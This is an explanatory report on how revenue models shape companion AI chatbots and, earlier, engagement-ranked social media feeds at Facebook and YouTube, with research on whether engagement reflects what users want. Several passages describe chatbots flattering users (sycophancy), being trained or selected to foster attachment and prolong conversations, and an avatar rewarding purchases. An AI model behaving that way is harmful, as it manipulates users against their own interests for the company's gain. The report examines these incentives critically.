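# Commercial incentives in companion AI: engagement, attachment and emotional exploitation

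## What companion AI is and how it earns money

Companion AI is software that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. The software is a chatbot that writes its replies with a large language model, a system that has learned from huge quantities of text how to carry on a conversation. Some companies make apps only for this purpose, but the term also covers general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT when people use them for companionship or emotional support, as many do.

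Definitions of companion AI differ on whether to include general assistants. In *Cruel companionship*, a critical study of the industry, Muldoon and Parke (2025) count only products designed to simulate a lasting emotional relationship. They exclude general assistants because, in their view, the financial incentives behind them are markedly different. That is a good reason to treat the two groups separately when discussing money, but not to ignore general assistants, which have far more users. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) compares two American state laws that instead define companion AI by what a system does. California's law covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's covers systems that remember earlier sessions, raise emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal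 life. Both exempt systems marketed for efficiency or technical help, so whether they cover a general assistant with a memory and a warm manner seems debatable.

### The products and their users

Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, is one of the oldest dedicated companion apps. The user creates a companion, chooses its looks and personality, and talks with it by text, voice or video. The app stores what the user has told it and sends messages unprompted. Luka presents Replika as a complement to human relationships, not a replacement for them. On Character.AI, users write characters (more than 18 million by May 2026) and other users choose one to talk to. Chai also offers a range of chatbots, and many of its users write interactive stories with them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five companion apps, found a similar range of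 designs. Replika and Nomi centre on a one-to-one relationship, while HiWaifu offers a marketplace of mainly anime characters and Linky offers one of mainly sexualised women.

Estimates of how many people use these apps depend heavily on which figures the companies choose to publish. Replika claims more than 42 million users worldwide but does not say how many are active. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that it had 2 million users, 500,000 of whom paid. The two figures are about two years apart and may count different things, but the most likely explanation is that most people who sign up do not stay. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, according to a sworn declaration by its chief executive reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) reports that Talkie,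 an app from the Chinese company MiniMax, had 11 million when Apple removed it in November 2026 over reports of sexual messages to children. The only figure for Chai is the company's own claim that "millions" enjoy it every day (Chai, 2026).

Surveys can count people who use general assistants for companionship, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults online had used a general chatbot for at least one social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. The survey defined these purposes broadly. Within that 27%, two-thirds had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. This means about 5% of American adults online had used a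 chatbot when lonely, and between 2% and 3% for romance. Those are still millions of people, but most of the 27% reported less intimate uses than a reader might assume from that figure alone. Of the same group, 83% had used ChatGPT for some purpose in those six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

A second survey from the same month, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), found that 35% of American adults had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Verasight counted any past use, including one-off trials, and respondents may well have differed over what counts as a companion app, which could explain why the 35% is higher than the first survey's figure for a broader product. The 8% is probably more useful for studying attachment. Use is more common among young people. Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which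 72% had tried an AI companion and a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. The pool of possible users is also growing. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) put the share of adults who ever use a chatbot at about half in February 2026, up from a third in 2024.

Companies and their investors also like to report how long people use their products. Minutes per day is one measure of *engagement*, the general term for measured use of a product, which can also be counted in messages, clicks or days active. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced its investment in Character.AI, it gave the average as two hours a day (a16z, 2023). The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* later reported a figure of 80 minutes from the company's then chief executive, close to YouTube's 84 and above Instagram's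 70. The sworn declaration of October 2026 gave about 120. None of these sources explains who counts as an active user, and both two-hour figures come from parties with a commercial interest, though one was given under oath. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) cites company documents that put the average for Talkie and its Chinese counterpart above 70 minutes. Even the lower figures are similar to the average for a large social network.

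### Four sources of income

*Advertising* is the most familiar of the four. A companion app can show adverts around a conversation or inside it. In HiWaifu, Rauh and colleagues saw a full-screen video advert that they could not skip every time they opened a chat. General assistants now carry adverts too. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that adverts in ChatGPT were earning $1 billion a year, on an annualised basis, less than 200 days after their launch. The system chooses an advert to suit the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, may draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI states that adverts do not influence the answers and that advertisers do not see private conversations. Both commitments matter, but advertising income still depends on use, because adverts need conversations to appear in.

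*Subscriptions* are usually offered alongside a free version. Character.AI's paid tier costs $9.99 a month. Rijo cites research by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io, which found that fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe. Fortune's figures for Replika imply 25%, but the same 500,000 subscribers would be little more than 1% of everyone who has ever signed up. Subscriptions can still bring in substantial revenue. Chai (2026) claims $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which projects the current rate of repeat payments over a year.

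*In-app purchases* are small payments for extras. All five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues had their own virtual currency, which users buy with real money and spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. A virtual currency makes it harder for users to see how much they have spent, and it tends to leave them with a small balance that gives them a reason to return. Linky also sells random draws of cards of varying rarity, which the researchers class as gambling. The user's relationship with the companion can also help sell purchases. Replika shows the companion's avatar behind the subscription screen, and the avatar responds warmly when the user buys something for it.

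The fourth source, *conversation data*, is harder to put a price on. A company can use conversations to improve its models, which attracts more users, who then produce more conversations. Andreessen Horowitz called this a "data flywheel" and counted it among Character.AI's strengths. A company can also use conversations to target adverts, or sell them. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, raised the concern in its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* that companies may sell to third parties what children tell a trusted confidant. This risk became more immediate when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit users' chats after the sale.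 The warning is only weak evidence that companies earn money by selling chats, and data probably earns most companion companies more through better models and better-targeted adverts.

### What a user is worth

To see what each kind of income rewards, it helps to work out what one user brings in before leaving. Businesses call this *lifetime value*. It depends on *retention*, the share of users who are still using the product after a given time, and on its opposite, *churn*, the share who leave in a given period. In its simplest form:

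**lifetime value = monthly profit per user ÷ monthly churn**

Dividing monthly profit per subscriber by the monthly churn rate gives lifetime value because churn determines how long the average subscriber stays. If a tenth of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months, so lifetime value is ten months' profit. This calculation assumes that churn stays constant, and it ignores the cost of attracting the subscriber and the fact that money next year is worth less than money now.

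Companion AI companies have to pay for the computing behind each new reply, so this *inference cost* rises with every message. A social network, by contrast, can show one post to a million people for almost nothing extra.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a subscriber pays $10 a month and sends 1,000 messages, each of which costs the company $0.001 to answer, leaving a profit of $9 a month. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber's lifetime value is $90. If the company triples the number of messages and the cancellation rate stays the same, its costs rise and lifetime value falls to $70. If the extra conversation also halves the cancellation rate, lifetime value rises to $140. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a user who pays nothing but sees adverts that bring in $0.004 a message.

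| Invented case | $10 subscription | Adverts at $0.004 a message |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages a month, 10% churn | $90 | $30 |
| 3,000 messages a month, 10% churn | $70 | $90 |
| 3,000 messages a month, 5% churn | $140 | $180 |

In the middle row, use triples but loyalty stays the same, which costs the subscription business $20 per user and triples the value of a user who sees adverts. More use increases advertising profit as long as an extra message brings in more than it costs, whereas a flat subscription makes more money only if people keep paying for longer. In the example, tripling a subscriber's messages pays off only if it brings churn below about 7.8%. At the same 10% churn, the most valuable subscriber is one who keeps paying without ever opening the app, and is worth $100 because there are no messages to answer.

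Subscriptions can still be harmful. People may keep paying because the companion does them good, because using it has become a habit, or because they are attached to it and would miss it. A company that tracks only churn, the rate at which subscribers leave, cannot tell these reasons apart. In the Elon University survey, which gives some idea of how attachment varies, 24% of the group would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and 36% would not miss it at all.

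Real businesses are also more complicated than the table, because most combine free and paid use. If one user in twenty subscribes, then at the invented prices above the other nineteen cost $19 a month to answer, more than twice the $9 that the subscriber brings in. The company has to cover some of that gap through adverts, purchases or limits on free use. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 from subscriptions for each hour of use, and that advertising on the social media model could raise this fivefold. If that estimate is roughly right, companies have a strong incentive to add adverts.

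Adverts can drive people away, however. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models when AI services that answer questions should show them. It finds that a company does best by showing an advert only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an answer without one, and that competition pushes the company towards fewer adverts. The model concerns search more than companionship. A user with months of shared history in one app may find it harder to switch, which would weaken the pressure to limit adverts. Advertising income also doesn't always depend on how long people spend in an app. OpenAI reports that most campaigns in ChatGPT now use payment by click or bidding for results such as sales, so two minutes spent choosing a sofa may well earn more than an evening of small talk.

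### From the business to the model

So companies have commercial reasons to want more use, longer loyalty or both. Does this pressure reach what they train their models to do?

Training adjusts a model over many rounds to increase some quantity, called the *training objective*. For chatbots, developers often use a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies. They train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, or generate several replies and send the user the one with the highest score. A reward model trained on accuracy ratings moves the chatbot towards replies that raters find accurate, while one trained on records of which replies kept users writing moves it towards replies that keep them writing.

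Commercial pressure can also shape a chatbot indirectly, through *A/B tests*, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. If a company tests two chatbots and keeps the one with better retention, and attachment caused the difference, then it has selected for attachment, even if nobody there intended to. Some commercial pressure may affect the product without changing the model, because daily rewards and notifications work regardless of what the chatbot has learned.

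Discussions of companion AI often conflate three separate claims: that companies seek engagement, that training raises engagement, and that users are harmed. The first is the easiest to support because some companies advertise it. Chai (2025), for example, describes its product as "designed to be the most engaging social AI". Supporting the second requires knowing the training objective and whether training increased use, and a slogan can't establish either. Muldoon and Parke join all three claims in what they call the engagement-wellbeing paradox, in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve. They grant that a service people value can benefit both developers and users up to a point. But they argue mainly from incentives, and a company may not act on an incentive, or may act on it and fail.

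Training that increases use does not necessarily harm users. It might make a companion funnier or better at remembering, and leave its users no worse off. Harm might also come from a model that nobody trained for longer use. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, training on their ratings can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In the Elon University survey, 35% of the group said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% said that it at times wants to keep them talking. These answers record how the conversations felt, but cannot show whether the cause was a training objective, a side effect of training for something else, or an ordinary polite follow-up question. Heavy use does not prove harm either, because people who are already lonely may talk to a companion more. To find out whether use causes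 harm, researchers need to compare heavy users with similar people who used the companion less or not at all.

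## How advertising shaped social media feeds, 2006 to 2021

More than a decade before companion AI became popular, social media companies were looking for ways to get people to spend more time on their platforms. Lawsuits, a large leak of internal documents and papers by the industry's data scientists have since made much of that work public. It is probably the best-documented case of commercial pressure influencing the software that selects what people see.

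### From adverts to a ranking score

A company that lives on adverts earns, roughly:

**advertising revenue = users × time per user × adverts per unit of time × price per advert**

Facebook earned almost all its revenue from adverts, which brought in $39.9 billion of its $40.7 billion total in 2017 (Facebook, 2018). In the last quarter of that year, adverts earned about 10 cents per daily user per day. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that 50 million hours a day was roughly 5% of the time people spent on the site (WGBH, 2018). That implies total use of around a billion hours a day and advertising revenue of about 14 cents an hour. The true hourly figure is probably somewhat lower, because the revenue includes Instagram, which Facebook owns, while the hours seem to exclude it. Even so, it is probably several times the 3 cents an hour that Ark Invest estimated for companion subscriptions.

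Some terms in the formula are easier to raise than others. Advertisers bid against each other for space, so Facebook cannot simply set a higher price. It can show more adverts, but users' reactions may build up slowly. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a paper from a workshop of specialists in online experiments, cite a test of advert numbers at the music service Pandora, in which the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Increasing the number of users and the time they spend seems safer, and a more engaging product can do both.

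For any of this to reach the software, a company has to turn it into numbers that its staff can act on. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe four levels at which a number can serve as a goal:

- The whole company may aim to raise daily users or revenue.
- A team may have six to twelve months to raise a metric above its level in a *holdout*, a group of users who do not receive the team's changes.
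- Before launching a single change, staff usually run an A/B test for a week or two and look at clicks, views and quality scores.
- The ranking software orders posts by predictions, such as the probability that this person will click on this post.

A company can therefore drop time as a goal at the top while its ranking software still favours whatever keeps people there.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Most of these experiments presumably test tiny changes, but the changes add up if every team keeps the versions that raise its metric.

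Facebook set goals for how much time users spent on its platforms. In a deposition reported in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026), Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said that the company had turned to other metrics during 2017. Aletihad (2026) describes emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he set out aims to increase time spent by double-digit percentages. According to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, an internal email from 2016 gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent".

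It is less clear when these goals ended. International Business Times reports that Instagram had an internal target of 40 minutes a day in 2023 and planned to reach 46 by 2026. If the report is right, at least one part of the company still had goals for time spent after 2017.

### Likes, watch time and feeds without an end

Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, gathering friends' updates on one page so that users no longer had to check each profile. It added the Like button in 2009. Because a like takes one tap, Facebook soon had an enormous record of who approved of what, and a model can be trained on such a record to predict future likes. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* traces the changes in ranking that followed. Facebook at first favoured news from friends, and then, in the early 2010s, posts that drew likes and clicks. This led to a flood of clickbait, headlines written to attract clicks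 regardless of the content they link to.

Ranking feeds by predicted engagement increases use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Facebook gave some users a feed closer to chronological order. Their time on the site had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote an employee's presentation from the same year, which called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". The employee also thought ranking had a drawback, though colleagues disagreed in the comments. The employee argued that if the software hides dull posts, users lose nothing by adding distant acquaintances as friends, so they end up with an audience they hardly know and share fewer personal things.

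YouTube also had trouble with clicks, which it used to choose recommendations until March 2012. Its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. YouTube began using time watched instead. Later that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explained that YouTube wanted to increase viewing over the whole session, including the next video and the ones after it. YouTube said that people who watch more are happier with what they find, and that more watching creates more chances to earn revenue. More watching does create those chances almost automatically, but YouTube was assuming that it also meant happier viewers, which was more reasonable to assume from minutes than from clicks.

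The early results were good for YouTube and seemingly for viewers. Business Insider reports that average watch time rose from one minute to four within a year, and that makers of misleading videos lost views and income. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. But watch time was also a flawed measure, because people watch a lot of low-quality videos. By 2019, according to Fortune (2019), YouTube's executives were talking about rewarding videos for responsibility, and the company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

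Other designs of the period lengthened use without relying on prediction. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom of the page. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Facebook began playing videos automatically in its feed in 2013, and YouTube made autoplay its default in 2015. Both designs let people continue without having to choose to.

Notifications can bring people back to an app after they have left it. According to *Facebook Notifications AI system*, by Meta (Facebook's parent company, renamed in 2021), the system's predictions include how likely a person is to open the app after receiving a notification. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people who reported problematic use received 27.4% more notifications than others and responded to a larger share of them. The differences were small relative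 to the variation between people, and heavier use may lead to more notifications rather than the reverse, because someone who comments a lot will get more replies.

### The "meaningful social interactions" formula

In 2017, comments, likes and reshares on Facebook were falling, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that staff feared users might eventually leave. Their article draws on internal documents, many of which later became public through Frances Haugen, a former product manager.

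In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the News Feed would give priority to posts that spark conversations and "meaningful interactions". Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The internal documents suggest that Facebook made the change partly out of concern for well-being and partly because engagement had fallen.

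Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how staff built the new metric in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that had given some posts a few more likes or comments, to predict how many more posts the recipients would then write. So the weights reflected partly what people valued and partly what would get them to post again. For the first half of 2018, Metz gives these:

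| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five words or word-like units. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Reports of the leak differ on some details. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives 15 points for an ordinary comment, and Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event replies. All three reports give 1 point for a like and 5 for a reaction.

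To rank posts with weights like these, the software predicts how likely a given person is to take each action, multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

**score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 5 × P(plain reshare) + 30 × P(long comment) + …**

If a person has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.5% chance of writing a long comment on it, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. A post about a local quarrel, with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a long comment, scores 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 and ranks higher. If only likes counted, the photo would score four times as high as the post. The formula also ignores what the comment says, so "what lovely roses you have" and an insult of the same length both earn 30 points.

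Facebook could also multiply the total by a figure for closeness: 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group, and 0.3 if they were strangers. If the quarrel is between strangers, its score falls to 0.285 and the garden returns to the top. If they are in the same group, the quarrel scores 0.475 and stays ahead. This example is simplified. Cunningham and colleagues note that a real feed algorithm often has hundreds of further terms.

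### What Facebook's staff found

Complaints began within months. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that its most divisive material was doing best. His example was a post about things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising it or arguing about race. Hagey and Horwitz also quote internal memos in which researchers called misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

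An internal analysis from November 2018, which Metz describes, found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The following spring, Facebook researchers reported on interviews with European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. In a December 2019 report quoted by CBS News, a researcher noted that people who commented to object to a post didn't know that the algorithm counted their comments as meaningful engagement and would show them more posts like it.

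This evidence is uneven. Publishers and parties had their own reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. The link between angry comments and clicks might well have existed under the old ranking too. Facebook's tests of changes to the formula are more convincing. One part of the formula boosted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. When staff reduced this boost for political and health posts, false content spread less.

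Experiments on how users felt found much smaller effects. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2018 test in which the new ranking increased by 0.5% the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. These results are compatible with the staff's complaints. If publishers and parties everywhere write angrier posts, the group without the new ranking sees them too, so comparing the two groups won't show the harm.

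Facebook did change some of the weights, cutting the boost for reshare chains on political and health posts in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was staff shorthand for meaningful social interactions), according to her memo. An undated Facebook plan to remove the boost from all posts, with particular concern for high-risk countries, also listed MSI and the number of sessions among the measures for judging the experiment. Facebook was therefore judging proposed repairs to the metric partly by whether they lowered it.

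The best-known change was to the angry emoji, whose weight fell from 5 points to 1.5 in early 2020 and to zero that September. Love, laughter and sadness had also carried 5 points, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out in objection to some press coverage implying that Facebook had singled out anger for a reward. Facebook's more likely failing was not asking early enough what each reaction meant. In 2021 it stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

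### When less use did not mean less money

Facebook's behaviour in late 2017 suggests that advertising did not simply push companies to maximise the time people spent on their sites. Facebook showed fewer viral videos, and by its own account cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day. In the same quarter, its advertising revenue was 48% higher than a year earlier. Daily users had grown by 14%, so revenue per daily user was up by about 30%.

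The formula at the start of the section helps explain this. At 14 cents an hour, the lost time would have been worth about $7 million a day, but a rise of just over 5% in advert prices would have covered it. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* quotes an analyst, Michael Pachter, who understood from the company that average revenue per advert was "up a lot". An hour of viral video may also have earned less than an average hour. A profitable advertising company could therefore afford to lose some of its users' time, though its revenue might have grown faster without the cut.

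The effect of the 2018 formula on time spent is disputed. Tests from August 2018, reported by Hagey and Horwitz, found that time on the platform fell while the number of daily users mostly improved. According to an internal note from November 2019, cited by Metz, the formula raised daily users, revenue and time spent looking at News Feeds. Both could be true, because people can spend longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook, but the two accounts may also rest on different tests. According to the same note, the formula reduced the number of daily Android users in India, and by early 2019 it was no longer an effective way to increase visits. Facebook had accepted less time in one place to keep people coming back as often, which is also a commercial aim.

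Notifications provide a cleaner example. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook filtered notifications so that users got only the relevant ones. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. Meta (2022) reports a related result from Instagram, which had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them, even though some would have opened the app anyway. When Instagram instead chose the notifications that would make the most difference, it sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement.

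This is probably because people who receive too many alerts learn to ignore them or switch them off. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a test on real users in which a higher limit on notifications slightly increased the number of daily users. A company that looked only at that figure would have sent more notifications. But the share of people the service could still reach drifted down, although the decline was not statistically significant because few people change their settings during any one test.

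### Short tests and long horizons

The notification experiment is one of several in which the first weeks pointed the wrong way. Sigerson and colleagues collect others:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Higher than the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook switches off some quality filters, including those for clickbait | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
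| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Recovers, then higher than the comparison group after three months |

Reversals like these seem to be rare, which is a reason to doubt that companies harm users mainly through impatience, or that longer tests would align their interests with their users'. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Most of the workshop's participants did not think reversals were common, and they suspected that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make interesting stories. They did think reversals were more likely for changes to content quality, though.

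The reassurance is also limited because two months may be too short a period. Facebook's quality filters took somewhere between one month and two years to show a benefit. Companies run few long tests and usually stop those with poor early results, so they would often miss a slow recovery.

Even longer tests would correct only the mistakes that hurt the business. In a training video about the 2018 change, a Facebook employee gave a business reason for protecting users: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." A company that measures retention over a year or two has good reason to remove clickbait and pointless alerts if they drive people away. But if people stay with something that is bad for them, it will look like a success by the same measure.

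Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they use a week of engagement to predict how a change to the model or its standing instructions will affect the number of daily users six months later. A companion company that tested a needier character for two weeks might see more messages but end the test before some users tired of the character.

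## Does engagement measure what users want? Research from 2018 to 2026

A company can learn from a longer test whether people stay, but not whether they are glad they did. Companies that rank posts by engagement usually assume that people choose what they want, an assumption economists call *revealed preference*. Researchers have tested this assumption on social media by comparing use with other evidence of what people value, such as their ratings of posts or how they feel after some weeks without an app.

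### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping someone will move it out of reach. The paper's mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self that reaches for the next item and a reflective self that cares how the whole visit turns out. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. It also assumes that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the company can harm them only by misreading their behaviour.

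The model has four main variables:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The authors call this "moreishness".

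On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then carries on for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs the person W in lost time and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases together gives:

**items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

Suppose that v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table shows what happens when a company changes its content in different ways.

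| Content | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q ≈ 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still (q = 0.9, p = 0.85) | 0 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows raise use from 10 items to 14. The first makes the user better off and the second removes most of the benefit, but a company that measures only the length of visits cannot tell them apart. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective self stays away. The company would see use climb steadily and then stop, much as some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

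Engagement can still be a good guide to what users want. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising use comes close to maximising value. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case a little more of it can help. Even when impulse plays no part, people may use something more without getting more value from it. For instance, a long series of instructional videos may hold their interest when a short one would have taught them the same thing.

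So use and value can diverge, but the model cannot show how often they do. Researchers have to measure value separately to find out.

### What people say about the posts they see

One way to find out whether engagement measures what users want is to ask them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the study collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

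The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary) and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24 SD. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Participants valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but valued the political ones less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Time spent therefore roughly matched what users said they wanted for tweets in general, but conflicted with it for political tweets.

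The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own ratings. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a larger pool might have given a better result. People can also sincerely ask for things that do them or others little good, and some may claim more respectable tastes than they have. Ratings of single posts can't show whether somebody regrets the hour they spent reading.

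### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hostile content holds people's attention or merely appears in busy feeds. The experiment used a browser extension that 742 people installed. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them, without telling them when the hiding began. It used software that predicts what share of readers would call a text toxic and hid anything above 30%, which removed 7% of what the group would have seen.

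Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. People saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media, so a company that cleans up its feed may lose some users' time to competitors. The company would also lose revenue unless advertisers paid more for a cleaner feed.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. People seemed to want more if the post was hateful, which suggests that they had clicked on something they would rather have avoided, but the evidence was weak. They did not want more if the post contained swearing, and they found that post more entertaining than a similar one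 without swearing. In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues keep the finding about curiosity but no longer mention users' welfare.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of a similar extension, with 664 people on Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit. The researchers expected that hiding toxic posts could either help or harm. It worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD and raised loneliness by 0.34 SD. Hiding a similar amount of harmless content at random had no such effect, so the cause was probably not just that people saw fewer posts. The harm was concentrated among people who mainly used Facebook or X, where more of the posts come from people they know. The researchers think people can get a sense of company even from an unpleasant argument, and learn from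 it what those around them care about.

If they are right, people who keep reading toxic threads may get some value from them, and some of the engagement lost in the earlier experiment may have been valuable to users. But the finding needs to be replicated. Another large trial, which also moved toxic posts down people's feeds, found no effect on wellbeing.

### Would people choose to use it less?

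Another approach compares what people do with what they decide in advance. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define addiction as a combination of habit, meaning that use today increases the desire for use tomorrow, and a lack of self-control, meaning that people use more than they would have chosen beforehand.

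To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. To test for self-control, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits that users mostly couldn't override on the spot. Limits were optional, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

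The often-quoted estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use comes from a model that combines these results. If people use their phones less today, they want to use them less tomorrow, so the effect of removing self-control problems builds up over time, to 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The 16% is a direct measurement, but the researchers had guided participants through setting limits and suspect that offering the tool alone would have reduced use less. The participants had also chosen to join a study of phone use, and they did so early in the coronavirus pandemic. When the researchers reweighted the sample to look more like the American population, the modelled effect was larger.

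Participants in the control group underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so most people seem to know roughly how much they will use these apps, even if they would like to use them less. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that people can judge what a visit will be like before they start it.

The time limits people set for themselves are better evidence of what they want than survey answers, because limits have consequences. But an earlier plan isn't always wiser than a later decision. Someone who allowed twenty minutes for Facebook and spent an hour talking to an old friend may not regret it.

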